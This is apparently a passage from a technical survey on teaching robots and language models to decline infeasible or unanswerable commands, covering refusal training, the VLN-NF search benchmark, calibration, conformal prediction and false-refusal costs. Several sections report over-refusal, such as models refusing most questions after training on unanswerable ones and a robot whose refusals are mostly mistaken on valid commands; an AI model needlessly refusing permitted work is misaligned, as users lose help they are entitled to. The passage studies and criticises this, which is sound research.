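The refusal rate depended on the share of unanswerable problems in training. At 1%, refusals hardly increased in any of the models. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average refusal rate jumped to about 90% only when the share reached 30%. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate rose from about 80% to 95% as the share went from 10% to 30%. Its accuracy on answerable problems was about 45% when half the training problems were unanswerable, compared with 55% when all the problems were answerable. Some of that loss may have come from training on fewer answerable problems.

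Faulty training data may also have contributed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of o3-mini's changes and judged 87% of them correct. Some of the others left the problem solvable, so the reward penalized the model for solving it.

Shi and colleagues point out that the models, trained only on maths, also learned to refuse unanswerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate on these questions rose from 1% to 94%. The researchers take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about what they know. But all the answerable test questions were about maths, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well.

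The main lesson should also apply to robots, because it follows from the reward and not from anything specific to language. But these language models could already write "I don't know", so RL had some refusals to reinforce. A robot policy that never holds still would probably first need to learn to stop by imitation, as in Jang and colleagues' fine-tuning, and then need a reward for stopping that depends on the scene.

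### Looking before declining

A robot often can't tell from one image whether an object is missing, because a mug it can't see on the counter may be behind the kettle. *VLN-NF* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which an agent has to search before it can say that something isn't there.

The agent moves through photographed buildings and follows instructions such as turning off the exhaust fan in the laundry room. For each instruction, a language model wrote a second one that named a plausible object absent from that room, such as a stool. Both instructions in a pair have the same building, starting point and room. An object detector checked every view of the room for the absent object, and people who reviewed 5% of the pairs found errors in fewer than 2% of those. The agent has to reach the room, look around and report whether the object is there. The test set has 718 pairs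 in buildings that weren't used for training.

Su and colleagues added a "not found" output to DUET, a navigation agent trained by imitation. They also built ROAM, a two-part agent in which a trained navigator finds the room and a language model directs the search inside it. The last column is the number of episodes with a correct report divided by the number in which the agent reached the room.

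| Agent | Reached the room | Share of room's objects seen | Reached it and reported correctly | Correct once there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUET | 53.8% | 69.5% | 33.8% | 63% |
| MapGPT | 30.0% | 63.3% | 14.0% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39.4% | 80.9% | 22.0% | 56% |
| ROAM with GPT-3.5 | 58.6% | 82.1% | 37.6% | 64% |
| ROAM with GPT-4o | 62.6% | 82.8% | 41.4% | 66% |

Su and colleagues conclude that imitation made DUET give up too early. In a demonstration, "not found" comes at the end of a search, but the last view may look much like the earlier ones, so nothing clearly shows that the search is complete. Their evidence is that DUET saw only 69.5% of the objects, but they don't report how often it gave up too early.

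ROAM with GPT-3.5 saw far more of the room than DUET but, once there, was only slightly more often right about whether the object was present. Half the instructions name an object that is present, so always giving the same answer would be right about 50% of the time. Recognising the object seems to be a large part of the remaining difficulty. When ROAM wrongly reported that a present object was missing, 56% of the errors happened because it never reached the room, 31% because it didn't recognise the object reliably, and 13% because it searched badly.

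The main score in VLN-NF penalises both giving up early and wandering. It counts only episodes with a correct report and multiplies the share of objects seen by min(x/ℓ, ℓ/x), where x is the distance the agent explored in the room and ℓ is the length of a reference search. Exploring half or twice the reference distance halves the score. Even the best agent, ROAM with GPT-3.5, scored only 6.1%, and DUET scored 4.2%.

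Searching changes p, and a short calculation shows how much searching is enough. Su and colleagues cite a study in which people misremembered where an object was about once in seven trials, so suppose that the mug is in the kitchen with probability 6/7. If it is equally likely to be anywhere in the room, and the robot has searched a fraction x without seeing it, Bayes' rule gives

p = 6(1 − x) / (6(1 − x) + 1)

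After the robot has searched 70% of the room without finding the mug, p is still 0.64. If it had to choose at that point between trusting the command and declining it, it should trust it. With a threshold of 0.53, declining becomes the better choice only after the robot has searched about 81% of the room. This assumes that the robot never overlooks a mug in plain view. If it sometimes does, it should search longer before declining.

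### Measuring whether confidence is right

All these thresholds assume that the robot's estimate of p is calibrated. Expected calibration error measures how far a system is from this. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share that were right, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) |share right in group b − average confidence in group b|

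Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. Suppose the kitchen robot responds to 100 feasible commands:

| Confidence | Commands | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 40% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10 points |

The calibration error is 0.5 × 15 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 11 points. If the test also includes 25 infeasible commands and the robot attempts them all with 95% confidence, the top group grows to 75 commands, of which the robot gets 40 right, and the error rises to 27.8 points. A test on feasible commands alone would still give 11 points.

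For a robot to use its confidence to decide which commands to decline, that confidence has to be higher for the commands it gets right than for those it gets wrong. Even a low calibration error doesn't guarantee this. The robot got 71 of the 100 feasible commands right, so if it had reported 71% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been zero, but it would have had no way to tell which commands to decline.

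Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026), in *BOKBO*, found that some common measures of a VLA's confidence fail this requirement. They tried to predict when OpenVLA-OFT and π0-FAST would use too much force, in a setting where the policy's action is copied several times with random noise added and the robot carries out the most promising copy. They tested two measures that need no extra computation, the probability the policy gives to its action and the disagreement between the copies. Both reflected the amount of added noise, with a correlation of 0.98, rather than the policy's uncertainty, and had almost no correlation with excessive force.

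When the variety came instead from sampling the policy's own output, the two measures became somewhat informative, correlating with excessive force at a magnitude of about 0.2. A small separate network given the camera images, the action and the task reached about 0.4. These results fit the earlier finding that OpenVLA's confidence barely distinguished its training instruction from a paraphrase. But they concern force, and neither study measured calibration on infeasible commands.

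### Asking for help

A robot that can talk can also ask the user whether a command is feasible before attempting or declining it. Suppose that asking reduces the return by a and always gets a correct answer. The expected return from asking is then pq + (1 − p)d − a. This is better than attempting if (1 − p)d > a, and better than declining if pq > a. With q = 0.9, d = 1 and a = 0.1, the robot should ask whenever p is between 0.11 and 0.90. When a is small, a robot that is unsure whether a command is feasible should rarely decline without asking.

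Conformal prediction can be used to decide when a robot should ask for help, even if its model's probabilities aren't calibrated. It turns the model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In 2023, KnowNo applied it to robots that plan with a language model. The model proposes several next steps as multiple-choice options and gives each a probability. If the conformal set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

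The threshold for the set comes from examples with known answers:

1. Collect 99 commands like those the robot will receive, with the right option for each.
2. For each command, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest.
4. For a new command, keep every option whose own score is no higher than that value.

If the 90th score is 0.7, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.3. If a user says "put it over there", the robot might assign probabilities of 0.48 to the rack, 0.40 to the plate and 0.12 to the stove. It would keep the rack and the plate, and ask which one the user means.

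The guarantee follows from how the scores rank. If the new command comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and when it is, the set contains the right option. This holds even if the model's probabilities are badly wrong, but a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks for help more often.

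The argument requires the commands to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of the 100 is as likely as any other. *Pause and Reflect* (2026), which applies a related method to reasoning in language models, notes that this is a weaker requirement than independence, but that the scores must not depend on the right answers for the new cases. Exchangeability fails if people start asking for things they never asked for during calibration, most obviously if all the calibration commands were feasible and some later ones are not. The right response to "open the refrigerator door" may then not be among the options, so the list needs an option such as "none of these".

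Even with infeasible commands in the calibration data, the 90% guarantee is an average over all commands. If one command in ten is infeasible, a robot could satisfy the guarantee by getting every feasible command right and acting on every infeasible one. Separate thresholds for feasible and infeasible commands would prevent this, but to choose the right threshold the robot would already have to know whether the command is feasible, which is what it needs to find out.

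Singh and colleagues used a similar method to decide when a VLA should hold back because of the expected force. With a limit of 5%, the robot acted on about 80% of decisions, and the share of executed actions that used too much force fell from 8.6% to 3.1%. Task success stayed about the same. With a separate threshold for each of the ten tasks, the limit held for the worst task in 93% of random splits of the data, up from 71%. This required at least 19 calibration examples per task.

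The method's guarantee is weaker than the paper states. It limits the share of all decisions that are both executed and unsafe. If the robot acts on 78% of decisions, a 5% limit on that share allows up to 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe. This may help explain why, with a single threshold, the share of executed actions that were unsafe stayed within 5% in only 86% of the splits.

### Which negative examples training needs

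Jang and colleagues' fine-tuned policy learned exactly the distinction that its examples required, so the choice of examples matters more than their number. For the kitchen robot, each of the following would rule out a different shortcut:

| Command and scene | Right response | Shortcut it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Empty string or nonsense | Hold still | Acting on every input |
| "Open the refrigerator door", no refrigerator | Decline | Acting on every sentence that looks like a task |
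| The same command, refrigerator within reach | Open it | Declining whenever the word "refrigerator" occurs |
| "Eat the cream cheese", cheese on the table | Decline | Acting whenever the named object is visible |
| "Turn off the stove", stove already off | Say that it is off | Acting without checking the object's state |
| "Switch on the cooktop", stove in view | Turn on the stove | Declining unfamiliar words |

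Training should include both refrigerator examples. With only the first, a filter that never looked at the scene could learn to reject the word "refrigerator". The pairs in VLN-NF change the object within the same room, but a robot also needs pairs in which the same command is given in different scenes. In both kinds of pairs, neither the words nor the image alone should be enough to determine the answer.

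Negative examples also have to reflect what the robot can and can't do. Training on Yeke and colleagues' question about the orange's smell, for example, would teach a robot with a suitable sensor to decline something it can do.

The share of negative examples changes the robot's estimate of p. Suppose that an unfamiliar noun occurs in 80% of infeasible commands and 10% of feasible ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a command with an unfamiliar noun is feasible:

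| Infeasible share of training | Feasible, given an unfamiliar noun |
|---|---|
| 5% | 70% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 11% |

With a threshold of 0.53, a robot trained on 5% infeasible commands should attempt such a command, and a robot trained on 50% should decline it. If users rarely give infeasible commands, the second robot will be too cautious and will needlessly decline requests about the "cooktop". Better cues from the scene would reduce this conflict, because the robot could rely less on the noun.

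### The cost of false refusals

When infeasible commands are rare, even a low rate of false refusals can produce more wrong refusals than right ones. Suppose that 2% of commands are infeasible, and that the robot declines 90% of those and 5% of feasible ones. That 5% is about the worst rate among the five checkpoints on which Jang and colleagues' gate worked. Of 1,000 commands, 20 are infeasible and the robot declines 18 of them. It also declines 49 of the 980 feasible ones. Nearly three quarters of its refusals are mistakes, and users may learn to ignore them or switch the safeguard off.

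A test that contains only infeasible commands can't detect whether a policy wrongly declines valid ones, and a success rate on valid commands doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. Jang et al. report how often their gate wrongly stopped a valid command, while Hsieh et al. and Shi et al. report only success or accuracy.

These errors are less serious if the policy asks the user a question instead of declining. The 49 wrong refusals would become 49 unnecessary questions, each of which the user could answer in a few words.
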